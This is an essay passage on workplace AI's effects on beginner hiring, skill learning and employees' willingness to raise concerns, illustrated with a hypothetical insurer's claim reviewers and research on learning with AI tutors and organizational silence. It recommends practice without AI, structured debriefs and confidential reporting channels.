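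Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Hiring freezes hurt beginners first. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried to rule out these other causes in their original 2025 study by comparing different jobs within the same company. This removes the effect of a bad year for the whole company, but not the effect of a fall in demand for one occupation, such as programming, across many companies. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, but its data end before AI agents became common.

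Hiring would recover if high interest rates were to blame. But whatever the cause, a company that hired few beginners in 2025 will have few people with five years' experience in 2030.

The insurer could train its own reviewers. Two trainees would cost $24,000 a month if each cost as much as a reviewer. Once all five reviewers had come through this training, it would pay for itself if it prevented 12 wrong decisions a month. For that, the share of errors they correct would have to rise by 1.2 percentage points. But the benefit would come years after the insurer starts paying, perhaps after the executive has left.

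### Whether beginners learn more or less with AI

The senior engineer at Anthropic who missed being asked questions may be right that juniors learn faster when they ask the AI instead. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI gained about a quarter more from a study session than students without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on measures of quality, though the study included only six.

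Other experiments found the opposite. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A third group, whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions, did even better in practice and not detectably worse in the exam than students who had practised without AI. Fan also cites a study by Shen and Tamkin, in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who learned without it, and did not finish significantly faster.

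These results depend largely on whether the student or the AI does the thinking. According to Fan, the students who gained most in the first experiment had asked the AI for explanations, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. That comparison could mislead, because better students may choose to ask for explanations. Bastani and colleagues assigned the two tutors at random, so their result is stronger evidence that the design of the tool matters.

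A manager can easily miss the difference between employees who have learned a skill and those who only perform well with AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could ask an AI for help. They did worse on their own afterwards than their results with AI suggested. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers, makes the same point about practice records and suggests that tests without AI can identify the people who have learned.

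The insurer's trainees should therefore decide a claim before they see the AI's answer, then ask it to explain any difference. Every few months, they should decide some claims without the AI. When a trainee agrees with the AI all day, her manager can't tell from her output whether she is learning from it or just copying it.

### What leaders stop hearing

Employees kept problems from their managers long before AI. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people and found that 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Many feared looking like troublemakers or damaging a relationship, and others thought speaking up would change nothing.

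A colleague can help someone overcome this reluctance by confirming that the problem is real. Suppose the AI misreads a clause, and as a result each of the insurer's five reviewers sees one strange refusal in the same week. A reviewer who asks the AI about her own case may get a plausible explanation and move on, but if the reviewers talk to each other, they have five cases and a reason to see the head of claims together.

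This argument is an inference from older research. Anthropic, and separately Chow and colleagues, asked about help between colleagues but not about warnings to managers, and employees may ask each other fewer routine questions yet still warn managers as often as before. The nearest comparison is remote work, which also reduced casual contact. In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied about 61,000 Microsoft employees and found that working from home left fewer connections between different parts of the company. Information that used to cross departments by chance probably spread less, though the study did not measure this.

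Talking to colleagues can also make people quieter. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Morrison and Milliken argue that employees learn from one another that speaking up is dangerous or useless. A new reviewer who hears from a colleague that the last person to complain lost her bonus will probably say nothing. If she asked an AI how to raise a concern, it might help her write a clear, polite message. Nobody yet knows whether asking an AI instead of colleagues makes employees more or less likely to speak up overall.

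More hopefully, people may be saving their colleagues' time for the questions that need it, as the Anthropic employee with the crucial 20% did. Edwige Sacco of the consulting firm KPMG told Axios that people use AI to prepare for conversations, and that she had seen no data showing that they talk less about "the things that matter". That is a good reason not to assume the worst, but it is only weakly reassuring because few companies collect such data. It is also hard to know in advance which questions matter. A reviewer who asks a colleague where to find a form may mention the odd refusal on her screen only because she is already standing there.

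### What leaders can do

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Some of Anthropic's engineers choose to practise by solving problems themselves even when they know Claude could do it. The insurer could make such practice part of the job. If the five reviewers each spent six hours a month deciding ordinary claims from the original documents, they would decide 120 claims at 15 minutes each. This would cost $3,000 and reduce the time for each claim in the queue from 7.2 minutes to 6.8.

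The work could count towards the random audit, with the reviewer as one of the two independent judges. The results would also show whether her skills are fading. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI. Nobody knows whether 24 claims a month would keep a reviewer in practice, so the insurer would have to watch the results and adjust the number.

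The insurer could go further and rotate its reviewers, so that one at a time spends a month deciding ordinary claims while a sixth reviewer covers her place in the queue for $12,000. If people get 3% of ordinary claims wrong and the AI gets 1% wrong, then over about 480 claims she would give about ten more customers a wrong decision than the AI would. The insurer should therefore compare her decision with the AI's before it sends a letter, and have someone else settle any disagreement. A trainee could work on the same claims and discuss the differences with her, much as Block's player-coaches are supposed to teach while they work. There is little direct evidence that rotation preserves a reviewer's judgement, so the insurer should try it with some reviewers first and compare how well they and the other reviewers catch planted errors.

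There is better evidence for reviewing mistakes together. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples and found that people who discussed their work afterwards in a structured way did about 25% better on average than those who did not. The insurer's reviewers could meet for an hour each month to go through errors from audits, appeals and planted claims. Each could also bring one approved claim that had seemed odd. The reviewers might then see the five strange refusals together. The managers who set the threshold and the workload should attend, because the reviewers can't change either.

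Such meetings fail if managers use them to rank people. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) found that hospital units with better leadership reported more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit them. The head of claims should expect reported errors to rise at first, and shouldn't take this as a sign that her reviewers are getting worse.

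She could also learn from the questions employees ask the AI. If 40 questions in a week concern the same clause, something is probably wrong with that clause. But employees will ask fewer questions if they know their manager reads them, so she should see only the topics and totals. Chow and colleagues' results suggest that a shared workspace could keep employees talking to each other, though the researchers warn against simply making all AI use visible.

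Some concerns will still be too risky to raise in a meeting. American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, instead of to the aviation regulator. An insurer could let reviewers report to someone outside the claims department, such as the person who checks the audits. Many employees stay silent because they expect nothing to change, so that person would need to tell reviewers what the company did about each report.
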